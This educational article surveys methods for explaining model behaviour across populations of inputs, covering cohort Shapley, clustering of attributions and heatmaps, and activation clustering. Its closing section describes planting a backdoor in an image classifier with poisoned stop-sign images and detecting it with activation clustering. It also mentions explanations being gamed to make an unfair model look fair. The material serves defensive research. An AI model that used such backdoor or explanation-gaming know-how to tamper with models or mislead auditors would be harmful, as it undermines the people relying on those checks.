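# Explaining a model's behaviour across populations of inputs

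## What it means to explain a population of inputs

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that studies what a model has learned and why it behaves as it does. Neural networks, the numerical models behind chatbots and image classifiers, need this kind of study because a training procedure, rather than a person, sets the millions or billions of numbers that determine their behaviour. Developers specify the procedure, but nobody can tell how a model will behave just by reading the numbers.

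Most interpretability methods explain one output at a time. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani et al., 2025) describes conventional methods as clarifying individual predictions. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), most methods for tracing a language model's internal computation recover the steps behind one token, the word or piece of a word that the model produces next. Other methods explain what a model does across a large group of inputs.

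### One reply and a million replies

Suppose a chat model tells a user to take a dangerous dose of a painkiller. An engineer who wants to know why can read the conversation, notice that the user claimed to be a nurse, delete the claim, run the model again and see the dangerous advice disappear. This explains that reply fairly well, but it doesn't explain the rest of the million replies the model gave that month.

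Suppose the model recommended a dangerous dose in 300 of the million conversations, and 240 of those 300 were among the 20,000 in which users claimed to be medical staff. The model's failure rate is then 1.2% in conversations with such a claim, roughly 200 times the rate of about 0.006% in the others. We can use these figures, which we could not have got by studying the first conversation, to answer a different question: what does the model do here, and how often?

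Group figures can mislead about single cases, too. Sixty of the 300 dangerous replies involved no medical claim, so applying the group pattern to one of them would give the wrong reason. The counts also don't show whether the claim causes the failure, since people who call themselves nurses may ask harder questions about doses. The engineer would have to repeat the deletion experiment over many conversations to find out.

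### Per-example, cohort and global explanations

A *population* is the full set or distribution of inputs that a claim covers, such as a month of conversations. A *cohort* is a part of the population that a rule picks out or an algorithm finds, such as the conversations in which a user claims medical training. A *per-example explanation*, which much of the literature calls a local explanation, accounts for one output on one input. A *cohort explanation* covers the inputs in one cohort, and a *global explanation* covers the whole population. Both are *group-level* explanations.

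Local and global explanations have very similar formal definitions. In *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026), a local explanation at an input $x^*$ is a simple model that closely imitates the original one on every input within some distance $r$ of $x^*$. A global explanation is a simple model that closely imitates the original on a whole task-relevant region, such as the inputs on which people intend to use it. The definitions differ only in the region, which can be any size. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Genomics* (2021) accordingly treats individual and population explanations as the two ends of a spectrum, with subpopulations in between.

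*Interpretability of machine learning based prediction models in healthcare* (2020) shows that explaining a cohort, the middle of the spectrum, can mean two things. An analyst can treat the cohort as a small population and explain the model's behaviour on it as a whole, or can combine explanations of its individual members. The two procedures can disagree. If the word "nurse" pushes the model towards a dangerous answer in half of the conversations and equally hard away from it in the other half, the combined figure is zero, even though the word affected the model in every conversation. A short rule fitted to the whole cohort might still capture the difference between the two halves.

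### Turning inputs into something comparable

To explain a model's behaviour on a group of inputs, an analyst first needs to describe each input in a common form. *Feature attribution* does this by giving each part of an input a number that measures how much that part moved the output. For a sentiment classifier reading "the film was not good", it might give "not" a large negative number. Barez and colleagues point out that such numbers show which parts of the input matter but not how the model processes them. Different attribution methods can also give substantially different numbers for the same prediction.

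An *activation* is the vector of numbers that a network computes at a given layer while processing an input. The standard version of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, produces 768 numbers per token at its last layer, and researchers often call each position in that vector a neuron. An *embedding* is a vector that represents a whole input, built so that similar inputs have vectors close together. For example, the embedding of "I forgot my password" is close to that of "I can't log in" and far from that of a bread recipe. Researchers sometimes use a model's activation as the embedding of a sentence.

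Once every input is a vector, an algorithm can sort the vectors into clusters. The best-known is *k-means*. The analyst chooses the number of clusters, k, and the algorithm places k centres, often on k inputs picked at random. It then assigns every vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its vectors, and repeats both steps until no vector changes cluster. For example, the inputs might be the numbers 1, 2, 9 and 10, with k = 2 and starting centres at 1 and 2. The first pass puts 1 in one cluster and 2, 9 and 10 in the other, so the centres move to 1 and 7. The input 2 is now nearer to the first centre, so it changes cluster, and the algorithm stops with {1, 2} and {9, 10}. Other starting centres can lead to other clusters. Every vector also has to join some cluster, so a few odd inputs can easily end up inside a large and otherwise ordinary one.

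Ordinary embeddings have a drawback for this work: a single coordinate has no readable meaning. A *sparse autoencoder* is an attempt to fix that. It is a second network, which researchers train on the activations of the first. Its encoder turns an activation $h$ into a much longer list of numbers $z$, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds $h$ from $z$. In the standard version that Barez and colleagues give, training minimises, on average over a large body of text,

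$$\lVert h - \mathrm{Dec}(z)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 .$$

The left-hand term penalises poor reconstruction, the right-hand term penalises large or many nonzero entries in $z$, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Each entry of $z$ is a *latent*. Researchers hope that each latent responds to one *concept*, a property that people can recognise and that many inputs share.

*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the method with latent 42, which is active on text about dogs. To label a latent, the researchers give a language model ten random phrases that activate it and ten that do not, and the model describes what the activating phrases share, here "mentions of dogs". To represent a document, they take each latent's highest value across the document's tokens. With the autoencoder they used, this produces a vector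 of 65,536 entries, most of which have a label in plain English.

There is some reason to doubt the labels. Barez and colleagues report that latents can duplicate one another, that a specific latent can absorb a general one so that the general one fails to activate when it should, and that many latents may play no causal part in the model's behaviour. It is also unsettled whether analysts need the second network. Researchers took up sparse autoencoders largely because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, and two groups challenged that view in November 2026. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, gave a judge model written descriptions of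 neurons in the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The judge predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage when the alternative was random text. If these results hold up, an analyst could count neurons instead of latents over a cohort.

### The same model on a different population

Write $e(x)$ for the per-example explanation of an input $x$, $D$ for the distribution from which the inputs come, and $C$ for a cohort. The simplest group-level explanation is an average, and Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CohEx*, define cohort explanation in this way:

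$$E(C, D) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[\,e(x) \mid x \in C\,\right] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e(x_i),$$

where $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are sampled inputs that fall in $C$. If $e(x)$ is a label or a sentence, a count or a written summary takes the place of the mean. *Prevalence*, the share of the population in which a behaviour occurs, is the special case in which $e(x)$ is 1 when the behaviour occurs and 0 when it does not, and $C$ is everything.

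$D$ belongs in the formula because the average depends on the mix of inputs. Suppose the word "urgent" has an attribution of 0.8 in messages from office workers and 0.1 in messages from students. If nine-tenths of the messages come from students, the average is 0.17, and if half do, it is 0.45. Two developers who analyse the same model on different customers can therefore honestly report different explanations.

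Sometimes $e(x)$ already depends on $D$. SHAP, a widely used attribution method, compares an input with other data, so its attributions depend on those data. *VARSHAP* (2025) compared two datasets that differed in how one group of points behaved, while conditions around a chosen point elsewhere stayed constant. SHAP's attributions for the chosen point changed, while those of LIME, which fits a simple model to the neighbourhood of a single input, stayed stable. *VARSHAP* presents this as an inherent flaw in SHAP, which seems too strong, since a comparison with typical inputs should change when the typical inputs do. However, an average of SHAP values over a cohort can carry information from outside the cohort.

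Descriptions in words also depend on $D$, sometimes strongly. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in BERT's last layer. The top sentences from a dataset of Quora questions were about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia began with a date and described an event, and those from novels described characters pulling documents and business cards out of briefcases and pockets. Anyone with only one of these datasets would have reached a tidy but wrong explanation of the neuron.

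Neuron 221 was not unusual, since Bolukbasi and colleagues counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four datasets. Random directions in the activation space looked just as meaningful as neurons. Both annotators saw a pattern in the top sentences for 27 of 33 random directions and 20 of 25 neurons. The researchers explain this partly by the fact that each dataset occupies its own region of the space, where neighbouring sentences are already similar, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction have something in common. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) attributes part of the problem to the practice of looking only at the inputs that activate a neuron most, which doesn't check whether other inputs with the same property activate it at all.

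The labels of a sparse autoencoder's latents also come from example phrases, so the same worry applies to them. It has been raised about newer work on neurons too. Four days after Tigges and colleagues published, testingthewaters (2026) asked in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* which prompts and documents lay behind their results, and proposed testing on gibberish, system prompts and attempts to break a model's safeguards. This is the right question for anyone who wants to predict how a model will behave in unfamiliar conditions.

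### Computation, outputs and use

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, urge researchers to specify precisely what they want to explain. For a population of inputs, this could be the model's internal computation, its outputs, or the way people use it. In the painkiller example, a claim about computation might be that a particular latent responds to medical credentials and that switching it off removes the dangerous answer. A fact about outputs is that 300 replies in a million recommended a dangerous dose. A fact about use is that users claimed medical training in 20,000 conversations, which would remain true if a different model had answered them.

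The choice of tool does not determine which of the three an analyst has explained. Researchers developed sparse autoencoders to study internal computation, but Jiang and colleagues apply one to text that other models wrote. A "reader" model processes the text, and its latents serve as labels for what the text contains. The result describes the other models' outputs, but it is not evidence of which latents were active inside those models as they wrote.

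Activations alone don't explain what a model computes, even when they come from the right model. Hu and colleagues distinguish information that a network represents from information that it uses. If a model's activations cluster by topic, a researcher can recover the topic from them, but the model's answers may not depend on it. To show that they do, the researcher has to remove or alter the topic information and see whether the answers change.

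Conversation clustering, the method used by Anthropic's system Clio, describes a model's outputs and how people use it, but not the mechanism behind the outputs. Paterakis and colleagues associate interpretability with how a model reached a decision and explainability with why. A list of conversation clusters and their counts shows neither, so it is an explanation only in the weaker sense that it reduces more text than anyone could read to a few regularities. Those regularities can still be valuable. For example, "The model gives dangerous doses in 1.2% of conversations where the user claims medical training" is precise enough for an engineer to investigate.

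### The steps the methods share

Most group-level methods go through some version of the same procedure:

1. **Choose a population.** It may be a month of conversations, a public dataset or a set of test prompts. A behaviour that never occurs in it cannot appear in the result.
2. **Represent each input**, as attributions, an activation, an embedding, a list of active latents or a one-sentence summary.
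3. **Group the inputs**, with a rule ("the user names a drug") or a clustering algorithm.
4. **Aggregate** within each group, by a mean or a count, or compare one group with another.
5. **Describe** the group in words. A person can do this, but at scale it is usually a language model.
6. **Check the description** on inputs that played no part in writing it, or change something in the inputs or the model and see whether the behaviour changes as the description predicts.

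The order varies. Some methods explain every input first and then group the explanations, and a global explanation needs no grouping at all.

Checking is the easiest step to skip, because the description usually sounds right. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The standard analysis found brain regions that predicted the emotions in the pictures. Méloux and colleagues argue that interpretability has the same problem, because attribution, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. They propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate with a stated uncertainty, and testing it against an explicit alternative.

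The obvious alternative to a group-level description is that the group has no real pattern. Bolukbasi and colleagues tested for this by mixing random sets of ten sentences in with the real ones, without telling the annotators which were which. Both annotators found a pattern in 4 of the 29 random sets, and only one did in 11 more. A language model that writes cluster descriptions should be tested the same way, with random groups of the same size as the real clusters.

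## Averaging and clustering feature attributions

The most direct way to explain a model's behaviour across a population of inputs is to compute a feature attribution for each input and combine the results. An analyst can average the attributions over the whole population, average them within cohorts, or cluster them to see whether the model relies on different features for different inputs. Most of this work uses Shapley values as the attributions.

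### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley proposed the value in the early 1950s as a fair way to divide a team's earnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, used it to define SHAP values, in which the team members are an input's features and the earnings are the gap between the model's output for that input and its average output. For any set of features $u$, let

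$$v(u) = \mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid x_u] - \mathbb{E}[f(x)],$$

the amount by which the expected output changes once we know the input's values for the features in $u$. With $d$ features, the attribution of feature $j$ is

$$\phi_j = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{u \,\not\ni\, j} \binom{d-1}{|u|}^{-1}\bigl(v(u \cup \{j\}) - v(u)\bigr).$$

The formula describes a procedure in which we reveal the features one at a time in some order and record the change in the expected output when feature $j$ appears. The value $\phi_j$ is the average of that change over all possible orders.

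Suppose a lending model uses only income and debt, and gives the average applicant a score of 0.3 and one particular applicant 0.9. Knowing this applicant's income alone raises the expected score by 0.3, knowing the debt alone raises it by 0.1, and knowing both raises it by 0.6. Income contributes 0.3 if it comes first and 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.4. Debt contributes 0.1 if it comes first and 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 if it comes second, so its value is 0.2. The two values add up to 0.6, the difference between this applicant's score and the average applicant's.

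Shapley proved that his formula is the only one that meets four conditions: the values add up to the total, features that contribute equally to every set get equal values, a feature that never changes anything gets zero, and the values for the sum of two games are the sums of the values for each. The fourth condition matters most here because it means that a feature's average Shapley value over many inputs is its Shapley value in the averaged game.

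### Three averages

Suppose that, among all the applicants, income adds 0.4 to the score for half and subtracts 0.4 for the rest. The signed mean is 0, which wrongly suggests that income has no effect. The mean absolute value is 0.4, which shows that income matters but not in which direction. If the analyst can find the two halves, the cohort means are +0.4 and −0.4, which show both the size and the direction of the effect in each half.

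The mean is zero because the expected output given the features in $u$ averages, over the whole population, to the overall average output. So $v(u)$ averages to zero for every $u$, and every feature's Shapley value does too. Mase, Owen and Seiler (2019), in *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement*, call such aggregates "uninteresting". A signed mean is informative only for a cohort, or when the analyst compares the inputs with something other than their own population, such as a fixed baseline.

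Practitioners therefore mostly report the mean absolute value. *$\phi$-Table* (2025) argues that this only ranks features by size, with no direction, uncertainty, fidelity or stability. Mase and colleagues instead square $v(u)$ before computing the Shapley values. A feature's average over the population is then the part of the variance in the model's predictions that it accounts for, and positive and negative effects on different inputs can't cancel.

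Effects can also cancel inside a single attribution, before any averaging, as *Regional Explanations* (2026) points out. Suppose a high income raises an applicant's expected score by 0.3 when we know nothing else, but lowers it by 0.3 once we know that the applicant has heavy debts. The Shapley value of income is then zero, although the model used it. Taking absolute values afterwards cannot recover the effect, so a small average is weak evidence that a model ignores a feature.

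Averaging can also hide a rare cohort. Suppose that, measured against a fixed baseline, a feature has an attribution of 5 for 1% of inputs and 0.1 for the other 99%. The overall mean is 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × 0.1 ≈ 0.15, and the mean absolute attribution is the same because all the attributions are positive. A hospital that tracked only this mean for a diagnostic model would see it rise from 0.10 to 0.15 when the cohort first appeared. Squaring the attributions helps somewhat because the cohort then contributes 96% of the total, but the root mean square is about 0.5, which describes neither group. The cohort's own mean of 5 does describe it, but the analyst must find the cohort before computing that mean.

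### Cohorts of real cases

Mase and colleagues propose cohort Shapley, which uses cohorts at an earlier stage, to compute the attribution for a single input. It addresses a weakness in baseline Shapley, a common way for software to estimate $v(u)$. Baseline Shapley keeps the input's values for the features in $u$ and takes the other values from a baseline input. The resulting hybrids can be impossible, such as a patient whose systolic blood pressure is lower than the diastolic. The training data contains nothing like these impossible inputs, so the model's outputs for them are unreliable.

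Cohort Shapley uses only real cases. For each feature, the analyst sets a rule for which people in the data count as similar to the target person, for example those of the same sex, or those whose age differs by less than a tenth of the range. Let $C_{t,u}$ be the cohort of people similar to target $t$ on every feature in $u$, let $\bar y_{t,u}$ be the model's average prediction for them, and let $\bar y$ be its average for everyone. The method sets

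$$v(u) = \bar y_{t,u} - \bar y$$

and puts this into Shapley's formula. A feature is important if restricting the cohort to people who resemble the target on it moves the average prediction a lot. Mase (2021), in a company article with the same title, notes that this requires only the data and the recorded predictions, so an auditor can use it without access to the model.

The choice of method can reverse a feature's importance ranking. Mase and colleagues trained a model on house prices in 506 areas of Boston and explained its prediction for one area, which was $28,380, compared with $13,430 at the baseline. Baseline Shapley ranked the local crime rate as the most important feature, while cohort Shapley ranked it among the least important. They traced the difference to a hybrid area that combined a crime rate and a zoning pattern never found together in the data. The model's prediction for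 this hybrid was far below its prediction for the real area, and baseline Shapley attributed the drop to crime.

One drawback of Cohort Shapley is that it describes patterns in the predictions and not necessarily what the model computes. In the same example, the model made almost no use of the zoning variable, and baseline Shapley gave it zero, but Cohort Shapley gave it a high value because zoning is correlated with a feature the model did use. This is helpful for checking whether a lender's model disadvantages a protected group through other variables, and Mase and colleagues recommend Cohort Shapley for that purpose, but they warn that a large value does not prove discrimination. The results also depend on the similarity rules, and a cohort that matches the target on many features may contain very few people.

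The method produces one set of attributions per person, so someone still has to find patterns among them. Mase and colleagues computed attributions for 1,045 passengers using a model of survival on the Titanic. Over the whole population, sex was the most important feature, followed by class and fare. When they plotted the passengers in order of predicted survival, they noticed a run of about 200 whose sex lowered their predicted chances but whose class raised them. Many were men travelling outside the lowest class. People can find such groups by eye with six features and a thousand passengers, but larger problems need an algorithm.

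### Learning the cohorts

Two obvious algorithms are to cluster the inputs and then explain each cluster, or to explain every input and then cluster the explanations. *Learning Groupwise Explanations for Black-Box Models* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) introduces GIME, which learns the groups and the explanations together, and compares it with both.

GIME builds on LIME, which fits its simple model, here a linear one, to the original model's outputs on slightly altered copies of the input. GIME fits only $K$ linear models for the whole dataset, where $K$ is the number of explanations a person is willing to read. It also learns a direction $r_k$ for each explanation, and assigns explanation $k$ to an input $x$ with probability

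$$p_k(x) = \frac{\exp(\tau\, r_k^{\top} x / \lVert x \rVert)}{\sum_{l=1}^{K} \exp(\tau\, r_l^{\top} x / \lVert x \rVert)},$$

where $\tau$ controls how sharp the boundaries are. Starting from k-means clusters, the algorithm alternates between adjusting the directions and refitting the linear models, each time reducing the expected error of the linear models around the training inputs. Because each direction involves few features, a person can read off where an explanation applies. For a model of cars' fuel consumption, GIME separated Japanese, European and American cars, and split the American ones by their cylinders. Cylinders affected the predictions for two of the four groups and hardly affected the other two.

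Gao and colleagues tested how well the explanations predicted the model's behaviour near inputs not used to fit them. GIME did best on all six datasets, but which of the two simpler methods came second depended on the type of data. On film reviews, explaining first and clustering afterwards matched the model's label 74% of the time, compared with 63% for clustering first and 77% for GIME. For the fuel model, which used tabular data, clustering first did better than explaining first, with an error of 0.16 compared with 0.37, while GIME's error was 0.13. The other text and tabular datasets followed the same pattern, so neither order is a safe default.

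They also asked five people to match unseen inputs to explanations and predict the model's output. With GIME, people predicted 84% of outputs correctly for the film reviews and 92% for the cars, compared with 76% and 80% for the best alternatives. Each person saw five inputs per method, so these gaps are only two or three answers out of 25.

CohEx, the method of Meng and colleagues, addresses a problem that remains even when the cohorts are good, namely that the average can carry information from outside the cohort. Two models that behave identically on a cohort should get the same explanation for it, but SHAP's comparison data and LIME's altered copies can both come from elsewhere. CohEx recomputes the attributions each time the cohorts change:

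1. Pick $k$ inputs at random as centres and assign every input to the nearest one.
2. Compute each input's attribution again, using only its own cohort as comparison data.
3. Average the attributions in each cohort.
4. Add or remove centres by trial and error, looking for cohorts whose members have similar attributions.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the result stops improving, then restart from new random centres several times and keep the best run.

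Distances between features determine which cohort an input joins, while the similarity of the attributions determines how good the cohorts are. Write $e(x; X_j)$ for the attribution of input $x$ computed within cohort $X_j$, and $\bar e_j$ for the cohort's mean. CohEx then minimises

$$\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\sum_{x \in X_j}\lVert e(x; X_j) - \bar e_j\rVert_2^2 \;+\; \lambda\sqrt{\max\left(\frac{k-k^*}{|X|},\,0\right)},$$

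where $|X|$ is the number of inputs, $k^*$ is the number of cohorts the analyst wants, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for exceeding it.

Meng and colleagues list five properties that a cohort explanation should have. It should fit the members of its cohort, which the left-hand term measures, and there should be few cohorts. The cohorts should occupy separate regions, since otherwise nobody can describe them. The explanation should be local, which the researchers test by randomising the model's outputs outside a cohort and measuring how much the cohort's explanation changes. Finally, it should be stable, meaning that repeated runs produce the same cohorts and adding a random input to a cohort barely changes its explanation. The researchers compare runs using the adjusted Rand index, which is 100% for identical groupings and about 0% for groupings that agree only by chance.

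They compared CohEx with VINE, which clusters the attributions alone, REPID, which splits the inputs with a decision tree, and a "hierarchical" version of CohEx that never recomputes the attributions. On a model that predicts hourly bicycle rentals, with SHAP values and about four cohorts, they found:

| Method | Misfit within cohorts (lower is better) | Influence of behaviour outside the cohort (lower is better) | Agreement between runs (higher is better) | Change after adding one input (lower is better) |
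|---|---|---|---|---|
| VINE | 0.66 | 3.60 | 80% | 3.08 |
| REPID | 1.16 | 2.53 | 100% | 2.11 |
| Hierarchical | 0.48 | 3.19 | 39% | 2.60 |
| CohEx | 0.32 | 0.50 | 44% | 0.10 |

The gain in locality is large, and it recurs in the other two experiments, on synthetic patients and images of handwritten digits. It also changed the content of the explanations. In the patient experiment, the model predicted a disease from age and family history, and LIME rated age as more important for almost every patient. Only CohEx identified a region where family history mattered more, because it compared the patients in that region with one another.

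The advantage in fit is less convincing. CohEx changes the attributions before measuring how well they agree, so its score is calculated from different numbers than the other methods' scores. Even so, when Meng and colleagues used SHAP on the patient task, CohEx fitted the attributions slightly less well than VINE and REPID, which fitted them almost perfectly. CohEx's weakest result is the agreement between runs, which was 33% to 44% in the three main experiments. An engineer who ran it twice on the same model and data could get two quite different sets of cohorts, each with a reasonable explanation.

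### Clustering heatmaps

For images, an attribution is a heatmap with one number per pixel. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) clustered heatmaps to find out whether image classifiers relied on spurious cues. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was actually watching its trainer's reactions.

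Their method, Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), begins with a heatmap for every image in a class. The researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the model's output and divides it among the neurons of each earlier layer in proportion to their contributions, until every pixel has a share. They shrank the heatmaps to 20 by 20 and linked each one to its most similar neighbours. If $W$ is the matrix of links and $D$ the diagonal matrix that counts each heatmap's links, then $L = D - W$ has one eigenvalue of zero for every group of heatmaps with no links to the rest, and one close to zero for every group with few such links. A sudden jump between successive eigenvalues therefore suggests how many clusters there are. The researchers used a normalised version of $L$ to compare classes of different sizes.

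The best-known result comes from a Fisher vector model, an older type of classifier, trained on a public collection of 9,963 photographs. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag from the same online image archive, usually in the bottom left corner. SpRAy found four groups of horse pictures. In one the model relied on the horse and rider, in another on hurdles and other riding equipment, and in the remaining two on the tag, in upright and in wide pictures. When the researchers removed the tag from a horse picture, the model no longer classified it as a horse, and when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the model's answer changed from "car" to "horse". This reliance on the tag was not apparent from test scores, since the model's average precision on horses was 80.5%, close to the 81.6% of a neural network that relied on the animals.

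The researchers already knew about the tag from individual heatmaps, but SpRAy recovered it without anyone looking for it. It also separated the pictures whose classification depended on the tag from the rest of the class. Clustering the photographs themselves did not separate those groups.

A second finding did depend on the clusters. Lapuschkin and colleagues had inspected the neural network's heatmaps for all 20 classes and noticed nothing wrong with the aeroplane class. SpRAy then isolated a small cluster in which the network relied on the top and bottom edges of the picture. To make pictures square, the developers had copied the border pixels outwards, which for aeroplanes usually produced plain strips of sky. A bright edge in a single heatmap looks like noise, but its recurrence across the cluster made the pattern clear. When the researchers changed the padding to test this, random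 noise at the edges lowered the aeroplane score the most, and plain sky-blue strips raised it for pictures that contained no aeroplane.

These successes involved shortcuts that were fairly common or visually distinct. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) tested SpRAy under harder conditions. It used eight small image datasets built so that a shortcut, such as a watermark or a hospital's typical colouring, almost always accompanied one answer. The exceptions formed groups of 1%, or eight training images. A ninth dataset, of ovarian follicles, had a natural shortcut, and its smallest group was about 8%. The task was to sort the images by whether the shortcut was present.

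SpRAy gave no usable labels on four of the nine datasets, even though Delzer and Bender tried several network layers, four clustering algorithms and sorting by hand. The failures included both datasets in which a person's gender was the shortcut for hair colour. Gender shows in many parts of a face at once, so the heatmaps do not form clear groups as they do when the shortcut is a tag in a corner. Some of the other datasets needed extensive tuning, and the researchers doubt that someone who did not already know the shortcut could have done that tuning. This is a serious limitation because people use SpRAy to find shortcuts they do not know about.

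### Errors in the attributions and the number of cohorts

Meng and colleagues argue that averaging makes attributions more reliable, as it does with weak predictors. Averaging reduces random errors, but not errors that the attributions share. In the Boston example, baseline Shapley overstated the importance of crime because it relied on an impossible hybrid, and Mase and colleagues note that many of the other areas have the same problem. Averaging over these areas would give a steadier attribution than any single one, but it would still be wrong. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025) cites work that deliberately used such unrealistic inputs to make an unfair algorithm look fair.

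Errors in the attributions can also change the cohorts. REPID produced identical cohorts in every run on the bicycle data when it used SHAP values. When Meng and colleagues switched to LIME, REPID's agreement between runs fell to less than 2%, and CohEx's fell from 44% to zero. The model and the data were the same, so the cohorts depended largely on the explainer.

The analyst also chooses the number of cohorts, and an algorithm will usually return as many as requested. An example in the documentation of the SHAP software library splits 500 sets of random numbers, standing in for attributions, into three cohorts of 182, 12 and 306. An analyst who saw a group of 12 in real work might well look for a reason behind it.

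Too few cohorts can hide a real group. Suppose half of the inputs have attributions around −4, almost half have attributions around +4, and 1% have an attribution of 5. With two clusters, the 1% joins the group at +4 and raises its mean only to 4.02. Three clusters may not separate it either. If the attributions in each large group have a standard deviation of just 0.2, k-means reduces the total squared distance more by splitting one of those groups in half than by isolating the 1%.

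The misfit within cohorts generally falls as cohorts are added and reaches zero when every input has its own, so it can't be used to choose the number of cohorts. The jump in eigenvalues that SpRAy uses is more principled, but Lapuschkin and colleagues show with simulated data that it disappears once the groups overlap heavily. Testing on new inputs is a better guide. Gao and colleagues found that, on a collection of newsgroup posts, GIME's explanations predicted the model's behaviour better as their number rose to about 15, and then slowly got worse. However, such a test finds the number that predicts best on average, and a cohort with 1% of the inputs has very little influence on that average.

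## Clustering a model's activations

Clusters of attributions change with the attribution method. An analyst can avoid this by clustering the model's activations directly. These clusters group inputs that the model represents similarly, but the analyst still has to work out what the inputs in each cluster share and whether the model's behaviour depends on it.

### Why inputs that look different can lie together

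Most classifiers compute each class's score as a weighted sum of the activations in the last hidden layer, so two inputs with nearly the same activations there must get nearly the same scores, however different they look. Training also tends to bring the activations of inputs in the same class together. To raise the "dog" score of a puppy on a beach and a greyhound on a racetrack, training moves both inputs' activations in the direction of the "dog" weights, and it doesn't reward keeping the beach and the racetrack apart. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) merged handwritten 7s, 8s and 9s into one class and found that the activations of the three digits were much less separate than those of digits the network had to tell apart.

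Language models show the same effect. In *Isotropy Cliffs*, Coskun, Rottach and colleagues (2026) gave five models multiple-choice questions and recorded the activation at the last token of each prompt. In one layer of Qwen3-8B, k-means with four clusters almost reproduced the grouping by correct answer, with an adjusted Rand index of 88%. The activations for a question about magnets and a question about frogs therefore tend to be close together if the answer to both is B.

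A model can also produce the same output for different reasons, and the activations for those inputs may then form separate clusters. Clustering activations is most useful in these cases, because the difference isn't visible in the outputs.

### From activations to named clusters

Suppose a developer wants to know what kinds of request a chat model distinguishes. The model computes an activation for every layer and every token, so the developer must first choose which ones to record. Many researchers use the last token of the prompt, where the model computes the first word of its reply. Others average over all the tokens in a sentence, which covers more of the content but obscures how the activations change within the sentence.

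These vectors have thousands of entries, and in so many dimensions the distances between points tend to become similar, which makes clusters harder to find. Researchers usually compress the vectors first. The standard method, *principal component analysis*, finds the directions along which the vectors vary most and keeps only the coordinates along those directions. A clustering algorithm, usually k-means, then groups the compressed vectors. Some researchers instead use HDBSCAN, which looks for dense regions and treats isolated points as noise.

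The developer then reads a sample of each cluster and names it. The name should capture how the cluster differs from the others, but comparing averages can produce a list of differences too long to help. In *Explaining Groups of Points in Low-Dimensional Representations*, Plumb, Terhorst and colleagues compared the gene activity of two groups of cells and found many hundreds of differences. Applying the 250 largest to a typical cell from one group was not enough to make it a member of the other. Their method searches for a short list of changes that is enough, and keeps the lists for different pairs of groups consistent.

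Language models now do much of the cluster naming. In *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) gave GPT-5.4 typical passages from each cluster and got names such as "known formula retrieval". They formed the clusters using one set of texts, named them using a second and tested them on a third.

### Activation atlases

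An early attempt to survey a whole network this way used a map instead of a clustering algorithm. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) ran a million photographs through the image classifier InceptionV1 and kept the activation vector for one random patch of each. They used an algorithm called UMAP to lay out these vectors on a flat map, with similar vectors close together. They then divided the map into a grid, averaged the vectors in each cell, and generated an image for each cell that would produce roughly that average. The atlas has regions for animal heads, fur, beaches, printed text and fruit.

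The atlas gave the researchers ideas for experiments. When they compared the activations behind "grey whale" and "great white shark", one image on the shark side resembled a baseball. The network seemed to use the same feature for red stitching and for a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. They pasted a baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, and the network's answer changed to "great white shark". In a larger test with ten patches of this kind and 1,000 images for each, about two in five answers changed to the class the researchers had predicted. Explanations of individual whale photographs would hardly have led anyone to try a baseball. However, the researchers picked the comparisons by hand and note that many comparisons yield no such patch.

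### Finding poisoned training data

Someone who can add examples to a training set can plant a *backdoor*, which makes a model misbehave only when an input contains a particular trigger. In one of Chen and colleagues' experiments, the added examples were images of stop signs with a sticky note on them, labelled as speed limit signs. The trained network classified ordinary signs correctly but classified stop signs with a sticky note as speed limit signs.

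The network gives the same answer for real speed limits and for the altered stop signs, but for different reasons, and Chen and colleagues designed *activation clustering* to detect this:

1. Train the network on the suspect data.
2. Record the last hidden layer's activation for every training example, and separate the examples by class.
3. Compress each class's activations to ten dimensions. The researchers used independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent directions and worked better than principal components.
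4. Split each class into two clusters with k-means.
5. Decide whether either cluster is poisoned.

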